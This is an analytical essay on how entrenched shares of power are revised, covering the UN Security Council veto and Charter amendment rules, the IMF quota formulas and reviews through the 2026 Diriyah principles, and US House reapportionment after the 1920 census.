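The governments that drafted the Charter in Washington in 1944 agreed that the great powers should have a veto, but not on how far it should reach. The Soviet Union, unlike Britain and the United States, wanted permanent members to keep it even in their own disputes. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin compromised. A permanent member would have to abstain from votes on settling its dispute peacefully, but it could veto sanctions or force against itself. The veto would not apply to procedural questions.

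Neither France nor China took part in the Yalta Conference. German troops had occupied Paris until August 1944, and Japan still held much of China. France owed its permanent seat largely to Churchill, who wanted a strong France in Europe, and China owed its seat largely to Roosevelt, who wanted it to become a great power in Asia.

Smaller states attacked the Yalta formula at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia proposed removing the veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. The great powers replied that even an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in military action, and that they could not promise to enforce decisions they had opposed. The Australian amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the delegates what defeating the veto would mean.

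The critics won the promise of a review. Under Article 109, if no conference to review the Charter had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on that session's agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference at an appropriate time and set up a committee to consider when, but no conference has ever met.

### What Articles 27, 108 and 109 allow

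Article 27(3) sets out the nine-vote rule and the veto for all non-procedural decisions. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The same paragraph contains the Yalta rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, which the Council has largely ignored for decades. In a debate on 15 June 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), Poland called this rule a practical way to constrain the veto without amending the Charter. The rule's effect would be limited because it covers only peaceful settlement, so a permanent member could still veto sanctions against itself.

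Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two thirds of the UN's members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. With 193 members, that means 129 votes and 129 ratifications. A permanent member can lose the vote in the Assembly and still stop the amendment by never ratifying it. It doesn't have to give a reason, and there is no deadline for ratification. France, for example, could keep its permanent seat even if the other 192 members all ratified an amendment to abolish it.

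Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call the review conference promised in 1945, and no permanent member can veto that decision. But as Samvada World's *UN Security Council Reform* (2026) points out, any change the conference proposed, including one to the veto, would still need the consent of all five.

### What has changed, and by what route

The only enlargement of the Council so far used Article 108. By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mostly through decolonisation, and the Assembly voted 97 to 11 to add four elected seats. Of the five permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by August 1965. It left their vetoes intact, and refusing would have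 offended the new African and Asian states whose support they were competing for.

China's seat passed from one government to another without a Charter amendment. The Communists had governed the mainland since 1949, but the defeated government in Taiwan kept the seat for another 22 years. The General Assembly treated the dispute as a question of who represented China, so Article 108 did not apply and no permanent member could veto the change. In October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat Beijing's representatives and expel Taiwan's, the only time a government has lost a permanent seat against its will.

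Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991, when President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership with the support of other former Soviet republics. Nobody objected, so the General Assembly held no vote, although Russia had only about half of the Soviet population. The following year the Assembly refused to let Serbia and Montenegro continue Yugoslavia's membership in the same way, which suggests that acceptance by other states mattered more than any settled legal rule. Ukraine has argued since 2022 that Russia never lawfully acquired the seat, but three decades of acceptance weigh against that claim. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members.

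These two precedents changed who held a veto but left the number of vetoes the same. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262. Samvada World explains that the resolution requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto and invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the meeting. The members that cast the veto speak first and have to defend their vote in public, but the Assembly can't overturn it.

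The resolution needed no permanent member's ratification, and Britain co-sponsored it. There is little sign that it has deterred vetoes. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said in April 2026 that vetoes had become more frequent, as Dawn's *‘Privilege for none’* (2026) reports.

### The failed plans of 1997 and 2005

In March 1997 Razali Ismail of Malaysia, then president of the Assembly, proposed a Council of 24. His plan would have added four elected members and five permanent members without a veto, two from industrialised countries and three from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Assembly would have approved the number of seats first and chosen the countries later. Italy and other opponents of new permanent seats feared that a small majority would push the plan through. The plan never came to a vote, and in 1998 the Assembly resolved that any decision on enlarging the Council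 would need the support of two thirds of all members.

Three rival proposals reached the General Assembly in 2005. The Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) wanted six new permanent members, who would not use a veto for at least 15 years. The African Union also wanted six but insisted on an immediate veto. Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea, proposed ten new elected seats and no permanent ones.

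The Group of Four could not reach a two-thirds majority without African votes. Its ministers negotiated a compromise with African counterparts in London, but an African Union summit that August refused to give up the demand for a veto. China and the United States also worked against the Group's plan. Neither had to use its power under Article 108, because none of the three proposals came to a vote.

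### The proposals of 2026

Formal negotiations began in 2009, and the Assembly has renewed them every year since, according to the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*. The African Union submitted a detailed model in April 2026. The ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands, who chair the talks, have suggested a compromise. The table draws on the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026) transcript for 21 January, its *General Assembly* transcript for 20 February, and a speech by the Kuwaiti co-chair, AlBanai (2026), in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*.

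| Proposal | New permanent seats | Other new seats | Veto for new seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 6 | 4 or 5 elected | Decision postponed |
| Uniting for Consensus | None | Up to 12 elected, some for 3 to 5 years with re-election | No |
| African Union | At least 2 for Africa | 2 more elected seats for Africa | Yes, while any veto exists |
| Co-chairs | None | 6 or 7 regional seats with renewable terms | Yes |

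AlBanai's "fixed regional seats" would belong to regions, and the General Assembly would elect states to fill them. A state could win re-election up to twice. He hoped this would be a compromise between those who want new permanent members and those who want only elected ones.

The co-chairs first put the idea in writing in their paper of 10 June, and both sides criticised it. The Group of Four said that a seat its holder could lose was just another elected seat. The final paper, circulated on 1 July, left open whether states could be re-elected without limit. Pakistan then objected that seats held in perpetuity would be too much like permanent ones, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026) transcript for 28 July. India found it ironic that states opposed to the veto would consider giving it to members nobody had yet identified.

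Uniting for Consensus argues that only regular elections make Council members accountable, and says that 59 countries have never served. It also warns that permanent seats awarded now would become outdated as the world changes. This is a serious objection to the Group of Four's plan, which would fix today's balance of power as the founders fixed that of 1945. The Group replies that adding only elected members would leave the present five in control. The African Union similarly objects to permanent seats without a veto, which it considers second-class membership, though it would prefer to abolish the veto.

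A review clause could answer part of the objection. The Nordic countries reported broad support for one in June 2026, and Romania mentioned an interval of 15 years. But the African Union doesn't want a review to put its new seats in question, and Pakistan denied that members agreed on the clause. Even with a review clause, each new permanent member might be able to veto the outcome of the review unless the amendment also changed Article 108.

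### What the permanent members want

France supports permanent seats for every member of the Group of Four and two for Africa, in a Council enlarged to 25 members. Britain supports new permanent and elected members, including permanent African representation. Both back limits on the use of the veto. France and Mexico lead an initiative, supported by 118 states, that asks permanent members to suspend the veto voluntarily in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes.

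China says that members agree only on adding elected seats. In the June debate it opposed new seats for developed Western countries and any artificial timetable. It urged caution about restricting the veto, which it regards as part of the foundation of UN decision-making. Russia also wants the new seats to go to developing countries and calls the Western group over-represented, which weighs against a seat for Germany. It says most delegations now accept that abolishing the veto is unrealistic, so only voluntary promises remain.

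The American position is less clear. In September 2024 the Biden administration backed two permanent African seats without a veto and an elected seat for small island states. When the Assembly renewed the talks on 28 July 2026, the United States did not speak about Council reform. It spoke only on the next item, to oppose a development summit it considered too expensive.

### How the excluded states block one another

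By July 2026 the Group of Four had counted 119 states in favour of adding both permanent and elected members. It complained that the co-chairs' paper called this majority merely "a significant number" of delegations. Uniting for Consensus replied that many states had not spoken and that some belonged to several groups. Even if the count is right, it is ten short of the 129 that Article 108 requires. It also includes states that disagree about who should get the new seats and whether those seats should come with a veto.

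Since an amendment needs 129 votes, any 65 states can stop it by withholding theirs. Africa has 54, so neither the Group of Four nor Uniting for Consensus can expect to win without substantial African support. The African Union wants to choose the holders of Africa's seats itself, which would avoid an open contest in the Assembly but eventually require its members to choose among themselves. The Arab Group, some of whose members are African, wants a permanent seat too. Caribbean states want a rotating seat for small islands, and Türkiye and Pakistan want representation for Muslim countries. The Group of Four rejects seats based on religion.

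Some of the opposition comes from regional rivals. Pakistan opposes a seat for India, Italy one for Germany, and Argentina and Mexico one for Brazil. Their arguments about elections may still be sound, but these states are unlikely to accept a compromise that promotes their rivals. Germany's prospects also suffered in 2026, when it lost an election for an ordinary two-year seat to Austria and Portugal. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* notes that Germany had announced its candidacy years later than its rivals, so the defeat is weak evidence about a permanent seat. Still, it shows that a state can't assume supporters of enlargement will vote for its own candidacy.

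The groups also disagree about procedure. The Group of Four wants to negotiate from a single text that lists competing positions. The United Nations' 2025 *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences* records that Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Arab Group want agreement on principles first. The talks follow the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so a dispute over the veto can hold up even the elected seats that almost everyone supports. Meanwhile, the permanent members can wait without having to refuse anything. The Maldives, which helped to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda in 1979, called the delay a failure at the closing meeting in June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary on the intergovernmental negotiations*.

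### The defence of the veto and the League's record

Defenders of the veto say that the UN can't coerce a great power without risking a world war, so the Council should not be able to authorise such coercion. Samvada World quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who in 1961 described the veto as a deliberate decision to make the Council incapable of enforcement against any of the five permanent members. Defenders also say that great powers will stay only in an organisation that others can't turn against them.

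The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gives this second claim mixed support. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1933, after the League's Assembly voted 42 to one to condemn its conquest of Manchuria, which fits the argument well. But the League's Council already needed unanimity for most decisions, so its members had a broader veto than the UN's permanent members have. Germany still left in 1933, over its demand for equality in armaments, and Italy left in 1937. The US Senate rejected membership, although the country would have had a permanent seat on the Council. No permanent member has left the UN, but nuclear weapons and Cold War alliances may explain more of their restraint than the voting rule does.

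The claim that the veto prevents war also justifies only some of the vetoes that permanent members cast. It is strongest when the Council considers force against one of the five. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a demand that it leave Ukraine, and attempts to enforce such a demand might have led to nuclear war. The United States repeatedly vetoed calls for a ceasefire in Gaza, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *UN Updates 2026 issue 2* (2026) records that China and Russia vetoed a draft in 2026 on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The Gaza and Hormuz drafts did not propose action against the states that vetoed them. A veto limited to enforcement against a permanent member would preserve most of the protection against great-power war.

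Ahmad, the Pakistani ambassador, proposes making the veto politically harder to use instead. If a Council of 26 kept the present ratio of nine votes in 15, a resolution would need 16 votes, so a permanent member would have to defy more states to block it. Its veto would still have the same legal effect, however. Ahmad would also consider requiring more than 16 votes, but that would make resolutions harder to pass when no member used a veto.

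The Assembly has been able to partly bypass the veto since November 1950, when the United States and its allies secured the Uniting for Peace resolution during the Korean War. If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including force. Any nine Council members can now call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto that request.

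In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their own attack on Egypt. The General Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a UN force, and British and French troops had left by the end of the year. American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the vote. In March 2022, 141 states used the same procedure to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly can only recommend action, so its success depends on what powerful states are willing to do.

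### Action outside the Council

A member's veto is worth less if other states can act without the Council. The political scientist Erik Voeten made this argument in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), which models bargaining between a superpower and other members with vetoes.

Suppose that responses to a crisis range from 0 (doing nothing) to 100 (a full military campaign), and that the United States wants 100 and Russia wants 20. Each country dislikes a response in proportion to its distance from the one it prefers. If the United States can't act alone, Russia will reject any response above 40, because 40 is as far from its preference as doing nothing.

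Now suppose that the United States can carry out the full campaign alone, but that acting alone is as bad for it as giving up 30 points. It will then accept a resolution only at 70 or above. Russia prefers 70 to the 100 it would otherwise face, so it has reason to approve a resolution it would have vetoed before. Russia can now use its veto to obtain a concession, but not to preserve the status quo.

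The threat to act without the Council doesn't always produce an agreement. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, because Russia and China opposed it, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without a resolution expressly authorising it. A government may prefer being ignored to endorsing a war that its public opposes. Both cases still support Voeten's point that a veto can block a resolution but can't stop the action itself. They also weaken the claim that the veto prevents dangerous uses of force, since it restrains states only as far as they need the Council's approval.

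### Whether the five vetoes rest on comparable power

The five permanent members have the same voting power in the Council but very different military and economic power. According to 2025 estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, China about 600, and France and Britain fewer than 300 each. In 2024 the United States spent about three times as much on its forces as China, while Germany and India each spent more than Britain or France. Germany and Japan also have larger economies than Britain, France or Russia.

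The mismatch between the five permanent members' privileges and their power developed partly after 1945, when Britain and France still ruled large empires. But the five were unequal from the start, because France had only just emerged from occupation and China was still partly occupied. The Charter was signed in June 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon, so nuclear weapons did not decide who got a seat.

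The argument that the veto is a safeguard against great-power war is strong for the United States, Russia and China. It can extend to Britain and France because enforcement against any nuclear state would be extremely dangerous. But India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, could then claim a veto too. Requiring the ability to project force around the world would mostly exclude those four, but it might also exclude Britain and France.

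Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989, so restraint in using it is a smaller sacrifice for them than it would be for the other three permanent members. Giving up a seat would be a much larger one. In 2018 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, suggested that France turn its permanent seat into one for the European Union. France declined, and under Article 108 no other state could make it agree.

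## Reviewing shares on a schedule: the International Monetary Fund

The IMF's treaty requires reviews of quotas, and its governors have completed 16. G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), written when Brazil chaired the group of large economies, counts ten realignments of shares in eighty years, some very limited. By contrast, the UN's members have never held the Charter review conference that the founders envisaged in 1945.

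### From quotas to votes

A member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026). Its quota of 300.7 million SDRs accounts for 3,007 of them, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. These raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06% of quotas to 0.09% of votes. The same number of basic votes is a tiny part of the United States' total, so its share falls from 17.42% of quotas, according to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*, to 16.49% of votes.

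Basic votes once made up a larger share of the total. The 44 countries at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the IMF, planned quotas of $8.8 billion. At one vote per $100,000, these quotas would carry 88,000 votes. The countries would also have 11,000 basic votes, or 11% of the total. By 2007 the growth of quotas had reduced this share to about 2%, even though the Fund had grown to 185 members. The 2008 reform raised it to the present 5.502%, about half the original share.

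### A formula built to fit a ranking

Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury during the war, described the origin of the first quota formula in his memoir *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994). In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who led American planning for the Fund, asked him for a formula that used national income, gold and dollar holdings, and foreign trade. White let Mikesell choose the weights but told him that the United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had already agreed on this order for the main wartime allies, and White did not mind where France ranked.

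Mikesell tried dozens of combinations of weights and trade figures. He also admitted to taking some liberties with the estimates of national income, which were poor for many countries. He arrived at this formula:

Quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. A country with an income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and a variation in exports of $0.5 billion would have a quota of $440 million, because the first bracket comes to $0.40 billion and the second to 1.1.

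At Bretton Woods, Mikesell told the delegates which factors the Americans had considered but kept the formula secret. The conference then bargained and settled on quotas of $2.75 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for Britain, $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union, $550 million for China and $450 million for France. Mikesell published his account half a century later, so he may have misremembered parts of the conversation with White, but the final quotas follow the ranking he described.

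### The 2008 formula

By the early 2000s the Fund was using five formulas together. In 2008 its members replaced them with one, which an IMF paper of that year sets out:

Calculated quota share = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

Each letter now stands for a member's share of the world total. Y is economic output, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power parity. O is openness, the sum of a member's current payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers. V is variability, or how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and R is its official reserves. The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members.

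Suppose an emerging economy, Plains, has 4% of world output at market rates and 6% at purchasing-power parity. Its blended share is 4.8%. If it also has 3% of openness, 2% of variability and 8% of reserves, the terms in the bracket are 2.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 4.0%. Raising 0.04 to the power of 0.95 gives 0.047, an increase of 17%. A member whose terms add up to 0.1% would get an increase of 41%. The Fund then scales all the results down so they add up to 100%, which leaves small members with a larger share than before and the largest members with a smaller one.

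The formula's result is only a guide. When members reviewed the formula in 2013, many wanted to drop variability, which had proved a poor measure of how much a country might need to borrow and largely duplicated openness. But members could not agree where its 15% weight should go, according to G20 Brazil.

Comparing Plains with Harbour illustrates the dispute. Harbour is a small trading economy with 0.5% of world output on either measure, 2% of openness, 1.5% of variability and 0.5% of reserves. The table also includes an alternative from Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, which drops openness and reserves and gives output a weight of 85%. All figures are before compression.

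| Formula | Plains | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula | 4.00% | 1.10% |
| Variability's weight moved to output | 4.42% | 0.95% |
| Variability's weight moved to openness | 4.15% | 1.18% |
| Boston University's alternative | 4.47% | 0.65% |

Plains gains from dropping variability no matter where its weight goes, but Harbour gains only if the weight goes to openness. Both can therefore support the reform in principle and still vote against each other's version.

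Boston University's proposal keeps variability, the measure the 2013 review found weakest, and uses a stronger compression factor of 0.903. Its main attraction is political, because it would increase the quotas of emerging and developing economies other than China while keeping the United States above the 15% it needs for a veto and China below 15%. Like White, its designers chose the weights with results in mind, though they published their reasons.

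### China, the United States, France and Belgium

The Fund updates the data for the formula every year, most recently in September 2025 with figures up to 2023 (IMF 2025). These updates change the formula's results but not any member's quota. Quota shares still date from the review agreed in 2010, as the Atlantic Council points out.

The table compares actual quotas with output, the largest part of the formula. The output shares are approximate figures for 2024.

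| Member | Share of quotas | Output, market rates | Output, purchasing-power parity | Output, 60:40 blend | Quota share ÷ blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.4% | 17% | 19% | 18% | 0.36 |
| United States | 17.4% | 26% | 15% | 22% | 0.80 |
| France | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 |
| Belgium | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5 |

China is under-represented by the full formula too. Output alone contributes 9 percentage points to its calculated share before compression. Even if China had no trade or reserves, and compression reduced its share as much as mathematically possible, the formula would still give it 7.8% of quotas.

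Including the rest of the formula changes the comparison for the other three members. The United States has much smaller shares of world trade and reserves than of world output, so the formula recommends a smaller quota than it has, although output alone would justify a larger one. Belgium's quota would match the formula if it had about 2% of the world's openness, variability and reserves, four times its share of output. That is plausible for such an open economy, so Belgium is heavily over-represented relative to its output but much less so, if at all, relative to the formula. France trades less for its size, so openness explains less of why its quota share exceeds its output share.

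### Why a review seldom moves shares

Any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, and the United States can block it alone. Some groups of countries can also block it, such as Germany, France, Britain and Italy. Together these four have 17.21% of quotas according to Intelpoint, which works out at about 16.4% of votes. Members that would lose from a realignment therefore have to approve it, and G20 Brazil identifies this as the main obstacle.

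A member's quota cannot be changed without its consent, but its share of total quotas falls whenever other quotas grow faster. Reviews therefore usually shift shares by increasing total quotas and giving more of the increase to under-represented members. No member's quota has to be reduced, but the members have to agree on a larger Fund as well as a different distribution.

To raise China from 6.4% of quotas to 14% without changing any other quota, members would have to increase China's quota to 2.4 times its present size, which would raise total quotas by about 9%. The American share of votes would fall from 16.49% to about 15.2%, just enough to keep the veto. If total quotas rose by 10% and the United States received none of the increase, it would lose the veto. Members could therefore correct China's share, but could hardly correct India's and Indonesia's as well unless the United States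 also paid in more or European quotas shrank.

The United States' veto was originally more secure. The 1944 treaty required 80% of the votes to change quotas or amend the treaty, and the United States started with about a third. An amendment that took effect in 1969 raised the threshold to 85% for quota changes in a general review. The United States still had more than 20% of the votes, so it did not need the higher threshold to keep its veto. The six members of the European Economic Community gained more, because together they had about 17% and could now block these changes.

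By the mid-1970s the American share was approaching 20%. A further amendment, in force from 1978, raised the threshold for amending the treaty to 85% too, so the United States could accept a smaller share without losing its veto. Under the old threshold it would have no veto today. Drafters have good reason to consider shares and thresholds together, because a member can give up votes and keep its power to block if it obtains a higher threshold in exchange.

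### The 14th, 15th and 16th reviews

The 14th review, agreed in 2010, shows that realignment is possible. The 2008 financial crisis had increased demand for IMF loans, and rich countries wanted emerging economies to contribute more. Members agreed to double total quotas, distributing 60% of the increase according to the formula and 40% by special rules based mostly on output. These rules were meant to close the gaps twice as fast for under-represented emerging economies as for advanced ones, and they protected the poorest members. G20 Brazil notes that the formula, only two years old, could not have produced the agreed shift alone.

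The increase depended on an amendment to the treaty about the Fund's executive board, which the United States did not accept until Congress approved it. On 17 December 2015, the IMF staff paper *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) was still proposing to give members another six months to consent. The paper also extended the consent period for the 11th review, which dated from 1998. Congress approved the amendment on 18 December, and it entered into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF, five years after the agreement.

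The 15th review changed no quotas. In 2019, members agreed only to change the mix of loans to the Fund, and they required the next review to include work on a new quota formula.

The 16th review ended in December 2023 with a 50% quota increase for every member. If the Fund had only two members, with quotas of 60 and 40, their quotas would rise to 90 and 60, and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. According to G20 Brazil, the Fund had never before increased quotas without realigning shares. The Express Tribune's *IMF agrees funding boost, extra Africa board seat* reports that sub-Saharan Africa did gain a third seat on the executive board, which grew from 24 members to 25.

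The increase is also smaller than the extra $1 trillion in lending capacity that Fitzgerald describes. Total quotas would rise from about 476 billion SDRs to 715 billion, but members would cut their loans to the Fund in return, and G20 Brazil says that lending capacity would not change. The benefit is that quotas are permanent, while the loans have to be renewed.

Members originally had until 15 November 2024 to consent to the quota increase. By 30 April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025). That was not enough for the increase to take effect. Six months later, 132 members had consented, according to a later IMF paper, but the additional 23 held only 2.56% of quotas, bringing the total to 72.78%. The United States alone held almost two thirds of the quotas belonging to members that had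 not consented.

In May 2026 the executive board extended the deadline for the fourth time, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in mid-October that he was still working to secure approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. On 17 October the committee of finance ministers that advises the Fund urged members to complete their approvals without further delay, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The increase was still not in force a month before the deadline. No member had lost votes when earlier deadlines were missed, because the board could always set another.

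### The Diriyah principles and the 17th review

The resolution that ended the 16th review asked the executive board to develop approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025, ministers decided to proceed in stages, starting with general principles. The board produced eight, the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April 2026.

Under the fifth principle, which matters most for vote shares, reviews should bring quotas closer to members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, while "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. This limit applies to both increases and decreases.

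The principles don't define "excessive", so the 17th review can still make large or small changes. If members treated a change of more than one percentage point as excessive, a country with 6% of quotas that was due 14% would need eight reviews. With five years for each review, that would take forty years, even if its economy stopped growing faster than the others. With a limit of four points, it would need two reviews. A country that was 0.1 points short could close its gap in one review under either limit.

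The finance ministers' committee endorsed the principles on 17 April 2026, according to its chair's statement (IMF, 2026). At the same meeting, rivalry among major shareholders kept the ministers from issuing a joint statement for the eighth time, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the Fund. They could agree on the principles partly because the text does not settle the difficult numbers. It also records members' disagreement about whether the 2008 formula still works.

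The 17th review is due by December 2028. In October 2026 the committee said the Diriyah principles would provide a basis for the review, and Bessent said any realignment should use a new formula. Members had not agreed on one. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that the Fund is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members.

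### How quickly shares should change

Supporters of a cautious approach to changing voting shares point out that the Fund lends its members' money to countries in trouble. If borrowers controlled the votes, they might loosen the conditions on loans, and creditors might then contribute less. This is a reason not to set votes by population or by need for loans, but it is a weak argument against giving more votes to China, which is a creditor and has the world's largest reserves.

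Some creditors also want to know how a member would behave with a larger share. François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the French central bank, said in 2023 that a revision was inevitable, but that the countries gaining from it, including China, would "have to accept common rules of the game". The Diriyah principles also say that representation brings responsibilities. Creditors can fairly expect this, but the same standard should apply to members that already have large shares.

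Another reason for caution is that governments need their legislatures' approval. Congress would probably reject a realignment that ended the American veto, and the Fund would then get neither the new money nor the new shares. Gradual changes have a better chance of passing, but they can be delayed as easily as large ones. Congress took five years to approve the 14th review, even though it kept the veto.

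Small trading nations can also argue that they have a strong interest in the Fund even if their output is small. They depend on foreign demand more than large countries do, and a crisis abroad can leave them short of foreign currency. The difficulty is how the formula measures openness. If a factory imports parts for $60 and exports the finished machine for $100, the formula counts $160 of trade, although the factory added only $40 of value. It also counts trade within the euro area, where members share a currency. Boston University argues that this double counting favours advanced economies.

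The strongest argument for faster realignment is that delay makes it harder. As China's economy grew, the gap between its output and its votes widened, and each review that left the gap alone increased the change a later one would have to make. A change may therefore be "excessive" only because earlier reviews did too little. Under-represented members also have less say over the conditions they must accept when they borrow, and G20 Brazil warns that repeated failures are weakening the Fund's credibility.

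But realignment would not help all developing countries. Boston University finds that emerging and developing regions outside Asia would lose votes, and that many of the poorest members would have smaller quotas. The poorest members' shares are so small that protecting them would take little from other members. A rule that no poor member's share may fall would solve most of this problem without delaying a larger correction for China or India.

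### Borrowing, regional funds and new banks

The Fund can raise money without changing votes by borrowing from its members. In 2009 China agreed to buy up to $50 billion of IMF notes, worth about 32 billion SDRs. The notes paid interest but carried no votes. If China had contributed the same amount through its quota, it would have gained 320,000 votes, and its share of the vote would have risen from under 4% to almost 16%, enough for a veto. The American share would have dropped below 15%.

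The Fund raised money quickly in a crisis by borrowing, when a dispute over quotas could have taken years. Borrowing also eased the pressure to settle that dispute, because members with too few votes had already supplied the money. The 16th review would replace some of the loans with quotas, but in proportion to existing quotas, so members whose share of lending had grown larger than their share of votes would gain no voting share.

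Countries have also set up regional funds. China, Japan, South Korea and the then ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations created the Chiang Mai Initiative, a currency-swap agreement now worth $240 billion. A member can draw 40% of its allowance if the others agree, but needs an IMF programme to draw the rest. No member drew on it in its first fifteen years as a joint fund. In 2014, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed on a $100 billion reserve arrangement, which also ties most of its lending to the IMF. These funds give their members a second source of help but still rely on the IMF to judge whether a borrower can repay.

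Development banks offer more independence, but they mostly finance projects such as railways and power stations and can't replace emergency loans from the IMF. China holds 26.4% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which gives it a veto over major decisions because these need three quarters of the votes. The five countries that created the reserve arrangement started with equal shares in the New Development Bank, where no member has a veto.

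It is hard to tell how much outdated shares at the IMF contributed to the creation of these institutions. Fifty countries signed the Asian bank's founding agreement in June 2015, six months before Congress approved the 14th review, so the competition may have helped persuade Congress. But China had other reasons to lead a bank, such as winning work for its construction companies and gaining influence over its neighbours, and it would have had those reasons even with a proportional vote at the IMF.

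Newer institutions can also have shares that stay fixed as economies change. When members of the Chiang Mai Initiative pooled their swap agreements in 2010, China (including Hong Kong) and Japan each agreed to contribute 32% of the total. Their economies were then about the same size. China's is now more than four times as large as Japan's, but the two shares are still equal.

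## Updating shares automatically: the US House after the 1920 census

The IMF's members have to approve every change in quotas, but seats in the US House of Representatives now move between states after each census without a vote in Congress. Congress adopted this rule in 1929, after failing for most of a decade to reallocate seats based on the 1920 census.

### A duty that depended on Congress

The Constitution requires a census every ten years and a division of House seats among the states by population. Each state gets at least one seat, and there can be no more than one for every 30,000 people. But the text gives no method of calculation (Steingart 2023, *Statecraft by Algorithms*). It also sets no size for the House and provides no remedy if Congress does nothing. Each new division therefore needed an ordinary law, and the old division stayed in force until Congress passed one.

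For more than a century Congress avoided most of the conflict over reapportionment by adding seats. The House grew from 105 members after the first census to 433 after the 1910 census, and to 435 when Arizona and New Mexico joined in 1912. According to *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023), Congress mostly chose a size at which no state lost a seat. By 1920 adding seats was becoming harder. Members had already given up their individual desks for long tables, and two former speakers wanted a smaller House.

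### The 1920 census and the failed bills

The 1920 census was the first to find more Americans in towns and cities than in the countryside. Reapportioning the House's 435 seats would have taken 12 seats from eleven states: Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Vermont. California would have gained three. The House would have needed 483 seats for no state to lose any, and its census committee proposed that number. In January 1921 the House voted 276 to 83 to cut the bill back to 435 seats, but the Senate never voted on it. That October the House voted 172 to 168 to send a bill for 460 seats back to committee.

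Some members objected to the count itself. Burton Sweet of Iowa called it unfair because war factories still employed men who had left Midwestern farms. William Vaile of Colorado argued that the founders would probably have counted only citizens if they had foreseen so much immigration. George Tinkham of Massachusetts wanted Congress to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty and take seats from states that kept Black citizens from voting. His demand gave southern members another reason to avoid the subject.

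Experts also disagreed about the arithmetic. The statistician Walter Willcox and the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington each told Congress that his own formula was the only fair one. Steingart suggests that members who wanted a larger House used this dispute as a pretext. The choice of formula seldom affected more than a few seats, according to History News Network's *The Harvard Mimeograph*.

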